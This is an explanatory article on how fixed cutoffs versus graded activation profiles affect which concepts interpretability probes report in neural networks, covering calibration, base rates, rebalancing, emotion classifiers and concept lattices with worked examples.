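# Fixed cutoffs and graded activation profiles in reading concepts from neural networks

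## What a concept probe outputs and where the cutoff comes in

A neural network turns every input into long lists of numbers, and interpretability research tries to work out what those numbers represent. One common method searches them for traces of a particular concept, such as fear, a dog or a point of company law, and returns a score for that concept. A researcher can compare the score with a fixed value, called the cutoff or threshold, and report the concept as "present" or "absent", or can treat the score as a matter of degree. This choice can determine which concepts the researcher reports the network as representing at all.

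### Representations, directions and probes

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector of internal activations for each token, which is the network's representation at that layer. This vector typically contains several thousand numbers (Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand, 2026, *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*). To get a single vector for a sentence, a researcher can take the last token's vector, average all the tokens' vectors, or keep the largest value in each dimension. The last token's vector can serve as a summary because each token's vector draws on everything before it. Averaging dilutes a concept that appears in only a few words, while taking the maximum preserves it but is more sensitive to outliers.

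Much of this work rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network encodes a concept as a direction in the space of representations. A probe is a way of finding such a direction from labelled examples. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) defines a linear probe as a binary linear classifier that predicts the presence or absence of a concept. The network itself stays frozen, and only the probe learns. The usual logistic form, which *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) uses to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, is

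p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here h is the representation, w is a list of learned weights of the same length, and b is the bias, a single learned number. The product w·h multiplies each entry of h by its weight and adds up the results. For example, an invented representation with three entries, h = (2, −1, 0.5), with weights w = (0.6, 0.2, −0.4) and bias b = 0.1, gives 1.2 − 0.2 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.9. This sum is the score, or logit, and the sigmoid converts it to 0.71.

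The weights also give the concept's direction. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained a separate probe on a small open model for each of six moral categories, such as care and loyalty, and scaled each probe's w to length one to get its direction. Each probe had 2,049 parameters and only 64 training sentences, so it could classify well even if its direction was fairly arbitrary. Reblitz-Richardson therefore retrained each probe on 200 resampled training sets to see how much its direction changed.

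Training a probe does not involve a cutoff. The standard loss, binary cross-entropy, is calculated from the graded output p, as −log p when the concept is present and −log(1 − p) when it is absent. People apply a cutoff afterwards, when they want a yes-or-no answer. The sigmoid gives 0.5 when the score is zero, so a cutoff of 0.5 divides the space along the flat surface w·h + b = 0. Any other cutoff c keeps the same direction w but shifts the surface to where the score equals ln(c / (1 − c)), which is about −0.85 for a cutoff of 0.3.

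A successful probe shows that a simple classifier can recover the concept from the representation, but not that the network uses the concept. The probe may also learn the concept from its own training labels instead of detecting it in the network, an older concern that *What are They Thinking?* repeats. A common check is to retrain the probe on shuffled labels, which should make its performance drop sharply.

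### Several concepts at once

Most inputs carry more than one concept. A multi-label probe handles this by giving each concept its own weights, bias and sigmoid, so each output can change independently of the others. *NepEMO* (2025), a study of Nepali posts on Reddit, uses a separate sigmoid and a cutoff, "for example, 0.5", for each emotion because a post can express fear and sadness together. This design doesn't suit the post's overall sentiment, which has to be positive, negative or neutral. *ConceptCoder* (2026) also uses separate sigmoids for programming concepts, because one statement of code can contain several.

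The alternative is the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. The outputs then sum to one, so one can rise only if others fall. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) uses a softmax probe to sort sentences into five personality domains. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) compares the two designs and prefers softmax because it found separate sigmoid probes less efficient at telling one class from all the others. That is a good reason to use softmax when exactly one class is correct, but a weaker one for emotions. Iyer, Koyejo and Shani (2026), in *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations*, trained probes that choose one label out of 28, so they kept only the 36,308 of 43,410 comments that had a single label. They acknowledge that this leaves out mixed feelings, which may be the most informative cases about where one emotion shades into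 another.

Suppose a probe for six emotions receives the sentence "They gave me the job, and I start on Monday with no idea what I'm doing." The sentence and the numbers below are invented, and the sigmoid and softmax columns use the same scores.

| Emotion | Score | Sigmoid output | Softmax output | Sigmoid above 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.646 | yes |
| Fear | −0.24 | 0.44 | 0.207 | no |
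| Surprise | −0.80 | 0.31 | 0.119 | no |
| Sadness | −2.75 | 0.06 | 0.017 | no |
| Anger | −3.48 | 0.03 | 0.008 | no |
| Disgust | −4.60 | 0.01 | 0.003 | no |

The sigmoid outputs add up to 1.56 because each is computed separately, so they don't have to sum to 1. If the score for fear rose to match the score for joy, the sigmoid output for joy would stay at 0.71, but its softmax output would fall from 0.65 to 0.45. At most one softmax output can exceed 0.5, so a cutoff of 0.5 on softmax outputs could never detect two emotions at once.

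The 0.5 list gives an interpreter only joy. The full list of graded values, the activation profile, also shows that fear is close behind joy, surprise is some way below, and the other three are far below surprise. That fits the nervous excitement most people would hear in the sentence. A second sentence, with 0.71 for joy and 0.02 for everything else, would produce the same 0.5 list but a very different profile.

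The list is short, though, and anyone can check it against a human label. The profile leaves open whether 0.31 for surprise means anything, and it quickly becomes unwieldy as the number of concepts grows. *How to Estimate Whether You Have Found Several Needles in a Haystack* (Henning, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) uses a set of hospital notes with 8,930 possible medical codes, so a full profile of each note would contain 8,930 decimals, too many for anyone to read.

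### Neurons, features and projections

Such numbers also come from sources other than probes. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses "unit" for any single number that a network computes from its input, including a neuron's activation, a probe's output, a projection on a concept direction and the activation of a sparse autoencoder feature. The question of the cutoff arises for all of these, and most lack even the apparent natural midpoint of a sigmoid.

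For a single neuron, researchers often binarise by rank, setting the highest activations, say the top 5 per cent, to 1 and the rest to 0. This fixes the share of inputs that count as active, while the cutoff value varies between neurons. The choice of share affects how a neuron is interpreted. In experiments on image networks, *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) found that lowering the threshold led automatic labelling to give neurons more colour labels and fewer object labels. It attributes this to a neuron responding to different concepts at different activation levels.

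A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a representation as a few active features out of a large set. The rule that limits how many features are active may already contain a cutoff, even though the outputs look graded. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026), the autoencoders keep only the strongest activations in each training batch, an average of 32 per token. After training, a fixed threshold replaces this rule, and it ranged from 0.74 to 0.79 across six training runs. Weaker activations are removed before anyone interprets the profile. The remaining values also have no fixed scale. Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, point out that a standard feature's activation grows with both the overall length of the input vector and how closely that vector aligns with the feature. The same number can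 therefore reflect a close match on a short vector or a loose match on a long one.

Projections on concept directions have the same difficulty. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) built 171 emotion vectors for Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They averaged the model's activations over stories about each emotion and subtracted the average across emotions. To display examples, they highlighted tokens above the 90th percentile of activation, a cutoff relative to the dataset. They also measured the vectors on twelve short prompts. Situations such as betrayal activated several emotion vectors at once, and the "loving" vector was active on all twelve prompts, including one about a break-in. Whether "loving" counts as one of the emotions for the break-in prompt depends on the cutoff.

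A cutoff of 0.5 can fail when applied to a different kind of score, as Hazenoot and colleagues show in their work on detecting environmental, social and governance topics in financial texts. They used 0.5 as the cutoff for their linear probe. For their concept vectors, they measured cosine similarity, the alignment between a sentence's activations and the vector, and the average values lay between about −0.05 and 0.03. A cutoff of 0.5 would have classified none of the 500 test sentences as containing any of the three topics, although the vectors ranked the sentences well. They instead fitted a separate cutoff on validation data.

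### Measuring how well a cutoff works

The standard measures are all calculated from counts. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a researcher tests the fear probe on 1,000 sentences, 100 of which express fear. The base rate is then 10 per cent.

| Cutoff | Fear present, declared | Fear present, missed | Fear absent, wrongly declared | Fear absent, not declared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40 | 60 | 10 | 890 |
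| 0.3 | 70 | 30 | 45 | 855 |

- **Precision** is the share of declared cases that are real. At 0.5 it is 40 out of 50, or 0.80.
- **Recall** is the share of real cases that the probe declares: 40 out of 100, or 0.40.
- **F1** is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 0.53. It stays low if either of them is low.
- **The false positive rate** is the share of fear-free sentences that the probe wrongly declares: 10 out of 900, or about 1 per cent.

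Moving the cutoff to 0.3 lowers precision to 0.61 and raises recall to 0.70, F1 to 0.65 and the false positive rate to 5 per cent. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, falls only from 0.930 to 0.925, and a probe that never detected fear would still have an accuracy of 0.90.

A low cutoff can produce a high false positive rate in real neurons. *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (2024) counted how many images without a given concept activated the neurons assigned to it. For "buffet", 33 per cent of the images from Google that lacked the concept produced an activation above zero. The share fell to 12, 4 and 1 per cent as the cutoff rose to 20, 40 and 60 per cent.

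AUC doesn't use a cutoff. It is the chance that a random sentence with fear scores higher than a random sentence without it, so the researcher compares all 90,000 such pairs and counts ties as half. An AUC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means ranking no better than chance. Because only the order of the scores matters, stretching or squeezing the scale leaves AUC unchanged, so a concept vector can have a high AUC even if none of its outputs are near 0.5.

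Some of these measures are less reliable than others when a concept is rare. Oikarinen and colleagues took units with known concepts, randomly removed half of each concept's labels or doubled their number, and checked whether each measure's score fell, as it should. F1 fell for 94 per cent of units when labels were removed and for nearly all units when they were added. Accuracy fell for only 24 and 70 per cent, and AUC for 95 and 59 per cent. They treat the unit's activation as the truth and the concept label as the prediction, so what they call recall is precision for someone who uses the unit as a detector, and what they call precision is recall.

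A probe is calibrated for fear if 44 per cent of the sentences to which it gives 0.44 express fear, and likewise for every other value. Henning and colleagues argue for checking this separately for each label, since overconfidence on one label and underconfidence on another can cancel out in a pooled figure. For a calibrated output, the concept is more likely present than absent above 0.5, and no other cutoff yields more correct decisions. They conclude that if another cutoff does give higher accuracy, the outputs were not well calibrated. A different cutoff can still make sense for other reasons, such as safety, where a miss may do more harm than a false alarm.

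A calibrated 0.44 is the probability that the label applies, not a measure of how fearful the sentence is, because a sentence can be clearly but only mildly fearful. It is also not necessarily the network's own degree of belief. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026), which calibrates probes for "true", "false" and "neither", cautions that calibration ties their outputs to the labelled categories but does not prove that the outputs match any credence inside the model.

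### Three positions on the cutoff

One approach is to apply a cutoff to decide whether each input belongs to a concept's class. The resulting yes-or-no statements can be used in logical tools such as formal concept lattices, which order groups of inputs by the concepts they share. A second approach keeps the full activation profile, on the grounds that the degrees of activation are also informative. A third sets a separate cutoff for each concept. *SRCWDNet* (2026) does this for satellite images because a global cutoff of 0.5 works poorly when some labels are rare, and *ActivationReasoning* (2025) does it before treating concepts as logical propositions.

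The disagreement is about three points. The 0.31 for surprise may be a faint trace of something the network represents, or it may be noise. Replacing the profile with ones and zeros discards information, but some of that information may not be needed. A cutoff chosen to suit one dataset may not suit the next.

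## Why a cutoff of 0.5 can hide a concept that the network represents

A cutoff of 0.5 is the right choice when the outputs are calibrated and a false alarm costs as much as a miss. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived the general rule by comparing expected costs. Suppose that an input has the concept with probability p and that correct decisions cost nothing. Declaring the concept present is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm. Declaring it absent has an expected cost of p times the cost of a miss. The first is no more expensive than the second once p reaches

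cutoff = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the cutoff is 0.5. If a miss is nine times as bad, the cutoff is 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) infer the relative harm from the cutoff. A doctor who treats everyone with a risk above 0.1 accepts up to nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one. It can make sense to act on something that is probably false. In Elkan's example, a bank refuses a large card payment even though it is most likely legitimate.

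A researcher who wants the main topics of a text may mind misses and false alarms equally, but one searching for any sign of a rare and dangerous concept probably minds misses much more. In some tasks 0.5 is close to the best cutoff, as Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?* for a model that decides when a software assistant should offer help. But choosing 0.5 by default treats the two errors as equally bad, whether or not the researcher has thought about it.

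### How rarity lowers the output

A concept may almost never produce an output above 0.5 because it is rare, even if the outputs are perfectly calibrated and the concept is easy to read from the representation. A small model with invented numbers illustrates this.

Let s be an input's projection on the concept's direction. Rescale it so that s follows a normal distribution with variance 1, with mean 0 for inputs without the concept and mean d for inputs with it. The larger d is, the better the representation separates the two groups. Let r be the base rate. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the concept is present are the odds before anyone looks at s, multiplied by how much more likely this value of s is with the concept than without it:

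p / (1 − p) = r / (1 − r) × exp(−(s − d)² / 2) / exp(−s² / 2).

Multiplying out the square cancels the s² terms. Taking logarithms, and writing logit p for ln(p / (1 − p)), gives

logit p = ln(r / (1 − r)) + d·s − d²/2.

This is a logistic probe with weight d, and the other two terms make up its bias. The base rate appears only in the bias, so a concept's rarity lowers its score by the same amount on every input.

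If r = 0.01 and d = 2, the AUC is about 0.92, which most researchers would call good. The first term is ln(1/99) = −4.60, so p reaches 0.5 only when 2s = 4.60 + 2, or s = 3.30. Inputs with the concept have an average s of 2, and only about 10 per cent of them reach 3.30. Among 100,000 inputs, 1,000 have the concept. With a cutoff of 0.5, the probe correctly flags about 97 of these and wrongly flags about 48 of the 99,000 inputs that lack it. Recall is therefore about 10 per cent and precision about 67 per cent.

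Inputs with the concept have an average s of 2, which gives an output of just 0.07. The cutoff discards even an output of 0.2, which is twenty times the base rate. That is reasonable when deciding about a single input, because four out of five inputs with an output of 0.2 lack the concept. But it would be wrong to conclude from a nearly empty list of detections that the network doesn't represent the concept, because the AUC shows that the information is there.

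Keeping d at 2 and changing only the base rate gives the following results at a cutoff of 0.5.

| Base rate | s at which the output reaches 0.5 | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 84% | 84% |
| 10% | 2.10 | 46% | 74% |
| 1% | 3.30 | 10% | 67% |
| 0.1% | 4.45 | 0.7% | 63% |

The separation between the two groups, and so the AUC, is the same in every row. A lower cutoff would find more of the rare cases but also produce more false alarms. Better separation would also help, but with a base rate of 1 per cent, d must rise to about 3.03, for an AUC of 0.98, before a cutoff of 0.5 finds half of the inputs with the concept.

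Van den Goorbergh and colleagues found the same effect in simulations with 3 to 24 predictors, set up to give an AUC of about 0.75. When the predicted event occurred in 1 per cent of cases, the median recall at a cutoff of 0.5 was 0 per cent.

### Other causes of low outputs

Strong regularisation can push outputs down further. A probe with thousands of weights can memorise a small training set, so researchers often add a penalty for large weights. A heavy penalty shrinks the weights towards zero, and the outputs bunch around the base rate. Suppose that in the example above a penalty cuts the weight from 2 to 1, while the bias adjusts to keep the average output at 1 per cent. The inputs keep their order, so the AUC stays at 0.92. But the output now reaches 0.5 only at an s of about 5.1, and recall falls from 10 per cent to about 0.1 per cent.

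A researcher can check for this by fitting a new logistic regression that predicts the true labels from the probe's scores. Its slope, called the calibration slope, should ideally be 1, and a slope above 1 means that the outputs are too close to the base rate. Regularisation need not do much harm if the researcher chooses its strength carefully. In a case study on ovarian tumours, van den Goorbergh and colleagues set the penalty by cross-validation and got a slope of 1.03. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported that regularisation also strongly affects the calibration of whole networks.

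Disagreement among annotators limits how high a probe's output goes, because the probe learns to predict the labels they chose. For *GoEmotions*, Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues (2020) had 58,000 Reddit comments labelled for 27 emotions or "neutral". Three raters read each comment, and two more joined if the first three had no emotion in common. At least two raters agreed on some label for 94 per cent of the comments, but three or more agreed for only 31 per cent. Raters also had instructions to select only emotions they were reasonably confident about, which keeps faint ones out of the labels.

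If 40 per cent of raters would see nervousness in a certain kind of comment, and a label needs two votes out of three, such a comment receives the label about 35 per cent of the time. A perfectly calibrated probe therefore gives it 0.35, and more data won't raise that above 0.5. The network may still represent these comments consistently, even though people disagree about whether "nervousness" describes them.

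Missing labels have a similar effect. Annotators working through a long list of concepts can overlook some, and dataset builders may remove labels on purpose. Demszky and colleagues dropped every emotion that only one rater had chosen, so a comment in which one person saw grief could enter the training data without that label. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) defines the labelling frequency c as the share of true cases that receive the label. A classifier that treats every unlabelled case as negative estimates the probability that a case is labelled, rather than the probability that the concept is present. If the omissions are random, the first probability is c times the second. With c = 0.4, an input that certainly has the concept gets an output of 0.4, which is below the cutoff. With c = 0.6, the true probability must exceed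 0.83 before the output passes 0.5.

Finally, the base rate may differ between training and use. Elkan proved how a probability should change when the base rate moves from r to r′ and the inputs within each group, with and without the concept, otherwise stay the same. In terms of odds, the correction is

new odds = old odds × [r′ / (1 − r′)] / [r / (1 − r)].

Suppose a researcher trains a probe on general text, where 1 per cent of passages have the concept, and then applies it to a collection where 30 per cent do. An output of 0.2 now corresponds to a probability of 0.91, but it still falls below a cutoff of 0.5. The opposite error can occur when researchers train a probe on equal numbers of positive and negative examples, as they often do. If only 1 per cent of later inputs have the concept, an output of 0.9 corresponds to a probability of 0.08, and a cutoff of 0.5 produces far too many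 false positives.

### Temperature scaling and bias shifts

Someone who suspects that outputs are too low may try to recalibrate them. The most popular method for neural networks, temperature scaling, cannot bring back a concept that 0.5 has hidden. It divides every score z by one positive number T, the temperature, which the researcher fits on held-out data:

p = sigmoid(z / T).

Temperature scaling divides the score z by a positive number T, which never changes the sign of z. The sigmoid exceeds 0.5 only when its input is positive, so an output below 0.5 stays below 0.5 at any temperature. For example, an output of 0.2 corresponds to a score of −1.39. The output rises to 0.33 with T = 2 and to 0.47 with T = 10.

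McKenna and Carse (2024), in *Calibrating Where It Matters*, use this property in a study of skin lesions. They wanted good calibration among the images with an output below 0.5, and they could fit the temperature on those images alone because changing it never moves an image across 0.5. Ordinary temperature scaling cut one network's calibration error in that group from 0.026 to 0.008 without changing which lesions would be classified as malignant at a cutoff of 0.5.

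Adding a constant to the score can move an output across 0.5. For example, adding 1.5 to a score of −1.39 gives 0.11, which raises the output from 0.20 to 0.53. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) found that temperature scaling alone often left class probabilities systematically too high or too low, and that a method with a separate bias term for each class had less of this problem. With two classes, temperature scaling plus a bias term is the older method of Platt scaling, p = sigmoid(a·z + b), where z is the score and a and b are fitted numbers. In a multi-label probe, each concept would need its own b because base rates and labelling problems differ between concepts.

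Shifting the bias by b and keeping the cutoff at 0.5 gives the same decisions as leaving the score alone and using a cutoff of sigmoid(−b), but only the shift changes the probabilities. If the base rate has changed since training, the shift corrects them. In the worked example with r = 0.01, the probabilities were already correct, so a shift would find more cases but make the probabilities wrong.

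Many researchers make such a shift, without describing it as one, when they give examples of a rare class more weight in training, duplicate them, or discard some of the common examples. Elkan's theorem shows that multiplying the number of negative examples by c / (1 − c) makes a cutoff of 0.5 behave like a cutoff of c. For c = 0.1, that means keeping one negative in nine or giving each positive a weight of nine, either of which adds ln 9 = 2.20 to the logit. Fully balancing the data at a base rate of 1 per cent adds 4.60 and exactly cancels the base-rate term in the formula for logit p. Logit adjustment does something similar after training for classifiers that choose one class out of many. *Long-Tailed Partial Label Learning via Dynamic Rebalancing* (2023) explains that this method subtracts the logarithm of each class's training frequency from that class's score.

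We can check this arithmetic against the ovarian tumour data of van den Goorbergh and colleagues. In their training set, 518 of 2,695 patients had a malignant tumour, so balancing should raise the logits by ln(2,177 / 518) = 1.44. They balanced the data in three ways, which made the logits too high by 1.32 to 1.50. Without balancing, ordinary logistic regression found 31 per cent of the malignant tumours at a cutoff of 0.5. Recall rose to between 69 and 75 per cent whether they balanced the data or instead lowered the cutoff to the base rate of 0.192. The AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.80, so balancing had not helped the models tell the two groups apart.

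Later work supports this conclusion. *Tipping the Balance* (2026) re-examined a range of published clinical prediction tasks and found that balancing often made the probabilities worse, while changing the cutoff on a calibrated model could provide many of the same benefits. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of a method that creates artificial examples of the rare class, reaches the same view. It also describes simulations with more flexible algorithms in which recalibration could not always repair the damage, so balancing doesn't always change only the bias. In 2001, Elkan had already advised training on the data as they are and applying the misclassification costs afterwards.

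### An emotion classifier at 0.5 and at tuned cutoffs

A publicly available classifier shows how much the default cutoff of 0.5 can hide. In *roberta-base-go_emotions*, SamLowe trained the language model RoBERTa on the GoEmotions comments, with a separate sigmoid output for each of 28 labels. The whole network was trained, rather than a probe on a frozen network, but the same question about the cutoff applies to its outputs. The model's documentation reports results on the test comments at 0.5 and at the cutoff that gives each label its highest F1.

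| Label | Test comments with the label | Recall at 0.5 | F1 at 0.5 | Tuned cutoff | Recall, tuned | F1, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gratitude | 352 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Annoyance | 320 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| Remorse | 56 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Pride | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Relief | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| Grief | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
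| Average of all 28 labels | | 0.40 | 0.45 | | 0.58 | 0.54 |

Average precision fell only from 0.58 to 0.54, a small price for the gain in recall.

With a cutoff of 0.5, an interpreter would conclude that the classifier cannot recognise pride. At 0.10, it labels eight comments as pride, and seven of them have that label in the dataset. About 0.3 per cent of the test comments express pride, so an output of 0.10 is more than thirty times the base rate. The evidence for relief is less clear. At 0.05, the classifier finds seven of the eleven cases but also produces 39 false alarms. SamLowe notes that relief has fewer than 100 examples among more than 40,000 training comments, so the classifier may not have learned it well.

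Rarity doesn't explain the whole pattern. Remorse is far rarer than annoyance, yet a cutoff of 0.5 finds three quarters of the remorse examples and only a sixth of the annoyance examples. A likely reason, given by Demszky and colleagues, is that remorse has a strong verbal marker in the word "sorry", whereas raters agreed relatively little on annoyance. The best cutoff also isn't always below 0.5, since for confusion it was 0.55.

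The tuned figures are probably somewhat too high. The documentation doesn't mention a separate set of comments for choosing the cutoffs, and with six examples of grief, a single comment changes recall by 17 percentage points. But *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a similar gain for BERT, an older language model, on the same dataset. BERT's average F1 across labels was 0.31 with a cutoff of 0.5, 0.43 with one tuned cutoff for all labels, and 0.45 with a tuned cutoff for each label, so most of the gain came from changing the shared cutoff.

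Some researchers keep the 0.5 cutoff but add an exception. *Addressing Data Imbalance in Transformer-Based Multi-Label Emotion Detection with Weighted Loss* (2025) assigns the highest-scoring label when every output falls below 0.5. This prevents empty lists, but it adds at most one label per input. It still misses a faint emotion alongside an obvious one, such as the fear at 0.44 in the sentence about the new job.

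### Why accuracy conceals the loss

At a cutoff of 0.5, the classifier's accuracy is 0.997 for pride, 0.998 for relief and 0.999 for grief, although recall is zero for all three. Nearly all of the correct decisions are that a rare emotion is absent. In the worked example with a base rate of 1 per cent, a cutoff of 0.5 misses 903 of the 1,000 inputs with the concept, but accuracy is still 99.05 per cent. A probe that never detected the concept would score 99.00 per cent. Choosing the cutoff by accuracy doesn't help, because with calibrated outputs accuracy is highest at 0.5.

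The problem gets worse when a researcher pools many concepts into one accuracy figure. Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, studied concept bottleneck models, which first predict a list of concepts for an image and then classify the image from that list. One of their datasets uses 312 attributes, such as wing colour, to describe photographs of birds, and the two birds they show as examples have 28 and 30 of these. One model declared about six attributes per image, and fewer than one in five was correct, yet its accuracy over all attributes was 88.2 per cent. For a bird with 30 attributes, a model that declared none would score 90.4 per cent. In contrast, 53 per cent of the attributes that another model declared were correct, but its accuracy was only two points higher than the first model's, at 90.1 per cent.

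*Based on Data Balancing and Model Improvement for Multi-Label Sentiment Classification* (2025) uses F1 and AUC to evaluate each label. The two are most useful together, because a high AUC with an F1 near zero suggests that the scores separate the concept well but the cutoff is in the wrong place.

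## The case for a cutoff: yes-or-no membership can be reasoned with

Defenders of a cutoff can move it if it is in the wrong place. They have good reason to keep one, because many uses of concepts require statements that are true or false. A rule such as "if a text gives medical advice and addresses a child, send it to a reviewer" applies only once someone has decided whether the text meets each condition. Similarly, an auditor may have to pass or fail a system, and an engineer may have to block an output or let it through.

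A yes-or-no claim is also easier to refute than a graded one. A single image of a crosswalk that leaves the neuron at 3 refutes the claim "This neuron exceeds 6 whenever an image shows a crosswalk." No single sentence can refute an output of 0.44 for fear, because that output is compatible with fear being either present or absent.

Someone who prefers grades can answer both points. A calibration check can show that graded outputs are wrong too, although it takes many cases. A yes-or-no claim is refutable only if the researcher fixes the cutoff beforehand and doesn't move it after a bad result. When it comes to acting on the output, Elkan's rule makes the right cutoff depend on how much harm each kind of error does, which differs between users. That favours keeping the grade until a decision has to be made. The case for an earlier cutoff therefore depends on whether membership helps with reasoning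 before the decision.

### A lattice built from yes-or-no entries

Formal Concept Analysis, which the mathematician Rudolf Wille founded in the early 1980s, turns a table of yes-or-no entries into a hierarchy. The rows are objects and the columns are attributes. In the invented example below, the objects are four sentences and the attributes are four emotions. "Job" is the earlier sentence about a new job, and the others describe a surprise party, a noise at night and a relative's diagnosis.

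| Sentence | Joy | Fear | Surprise | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| Party | 0.83 | 0.12 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| Noise | 0.04 | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| Diagnosis | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.91 |

With a cutoff of 0.5, Job has joy, Party has joy and surprise, Noise has fear and surprise, and Diagnosis has fear and sadness.

The method uses two derivation operators, both written with a prime. For a set A of objects, A′ is the set of attributes that all of them share. For a set B of attributes, B′ is the set of objects that have all of them. A formal concept is a pair (A, B) in which A′ = B and B′ = A. In this vocabulary, fear is an attribute, not a formal concept.

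We can find a formal concept by starting with Job alone. {Job}′ is {joy}, but {joy}′ is {Job, Party}, so the pair ({Job}, {joy}) is not a formal concept. Applying the first operator again gives {Job, Party}′ = {joy}, so ({Job, Party}, {joy}) is a formal concept.

One formal concept lies below another if its objects are a subset of the other's. Its attributes then include all of the other's. Any two formal concepts have a highest one below both and a lowest one above both, and an order with this property is called a lattice. For example, the highest formal concept below both joy and surprise is ({Party}, {joy, surprise}). The lowest one above both contains all four sentences, which have no emotion in common.

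| Shared emotions | Sentences at a cutoff of 0.5 | Sentences at a cutoff of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | All four | All four |
| Joy | Job, Party | Job, Party |
| Fear | Noise, Diagnosis | Job, Noise, Diagnosis |
| Surprise | Party, Noise | Party, Noise |
| Joy, surprise | Party | Party |
| Fear, surprise | Noise | Noise |
| Fear, sadness | Diagnosis | Diagnosis |
| Joy, fear | Not a formal concept | Job |
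| All four | None | None |

With a cutoff of 0.5, the lattice has eight formal concepts. It supports exact statements about these sentences, such as "every sentence with sadness also has fear" and "no sentence has both joy and fear". Lowering the cutoff to 0.4 changes only one entry, fear in Job, which has a value of 0.44. Three sentences then have fear instead of two, the lattice gains a ninth formal concept, and the statement about joy and fear becomes false. Raising the cutoff to 0.65 instead would remove fear from Diagnosis, where its value is 0.62, and make the statement about sadness false.

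This sensitivity is the main objection to the method. The finished lattice doesn't show that one rule depended on a score of 0.44 and another on a score of 0.62. Soft versions of the lattice keep these degrees, and logic can work with them too. Fuzzy logic often gives "joy and fear" the smaller of the two scores, here 0.44, so a small change in a score changes the result only slightly. But while "and" has only one meaning for ones and zeros, someone has to choose how to combine degrees, and multiplying them would give 0.31 instead.

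### Rules over thresholded features

*ActivationReasoning* applies ordinary logic to a language model's activations. It attaches a sparse autoencoder to a late layer and gives each concept a name, a score calculated from one or more features, and a cutoff. If labelled tokens are available, it uses the cutoff with the highest balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on tokens with the concept and the accuracy on tokens without it. Unlike plain accuracy, balanced accuracy can't be high if the cutoff misses nearly all instances of a rare concept. For concepts defined by hand, the default cutoff is zero.

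The system treats each concept whose activation is above its cutoff as a true proposition. A rule engine then applies rules written by the user until nothing new follows. For example, it can derive "Golden Gate Bridge" from "Bridge", "San Francisco" and "USA", even if no feature represents the landmark. The system can also push the model's activations towards a derived concept to steer its answer.

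The experiments used two small models from 2024, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. In PrOntoQA, the model must decide whether a statement follows, in up to five steps, from rules about invented creatures, such as "each zumpus is a wumpus". In Rail2Country, the colours of a train's cars identify a country by its flag. One version names the colours, and the other describes them with similes such as "like a tomato". ProverQA is worded more naturally and allows a third answer, "uncertain". The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with OpenAI's larger GPT-4o for comparison.

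| Task | Llama | Llama with rules | Gemma | Gemma with rules | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA, one step | 51.0 | 95.0 | 48.5 | 93.5 | 97.3 |
| PrOntoQA, five steps | 50.3 | 95.3 | 47.9 | 93.5 | 66.4 |
| Rail2Country, named colours | 41.0 | 74.7 | 35.3 | 93.7 | 82.7 |
| Rail2Country, similes | 29.7 | 62.7 | 25.7 | 86.0 | 69.0 |
| ProverQA, easy | 43.6 | 92.8 | 39.4 | 94.0 | 81.0 |
| ProverQA, hard | 36.8 | 70.8 | 25.8 | 69.6 | 46.4 |

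Accuracy barely changed between one step and five, as one would expect when the propositions are right and a logic engine draws the inferences. The comparison isn't quite even, because the system received the rules in the engine's own notation, while the models in the table had to work from text. Instruction-tuned versions of the small models that received the same structured rules still scored about 50 per cent on PrOntoQA, but they had no engine to run them. On Rail2Country, Llama did better without the system when it reasoned step by step and combined several sampled answers, scoring 91.3 per cent with named colours and 83.7 per cent with similes.

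A fourth task, BeaverTails, involves detecting unsafe text in 14 categories, with rules such as "terrorism implies unsafe". Using the single most active feature for each category gave an average balanced accuracy of 57.9 per cent. Using the system's concepts raised this to 73.4 per cent with one feature per concept, 79.2 per cent with several features and 83.0 per cent with small decision trees, which can apply different cutoffs to different features. Balanced accuracy for misinformation remained low, at 62.0 per cent with trees.

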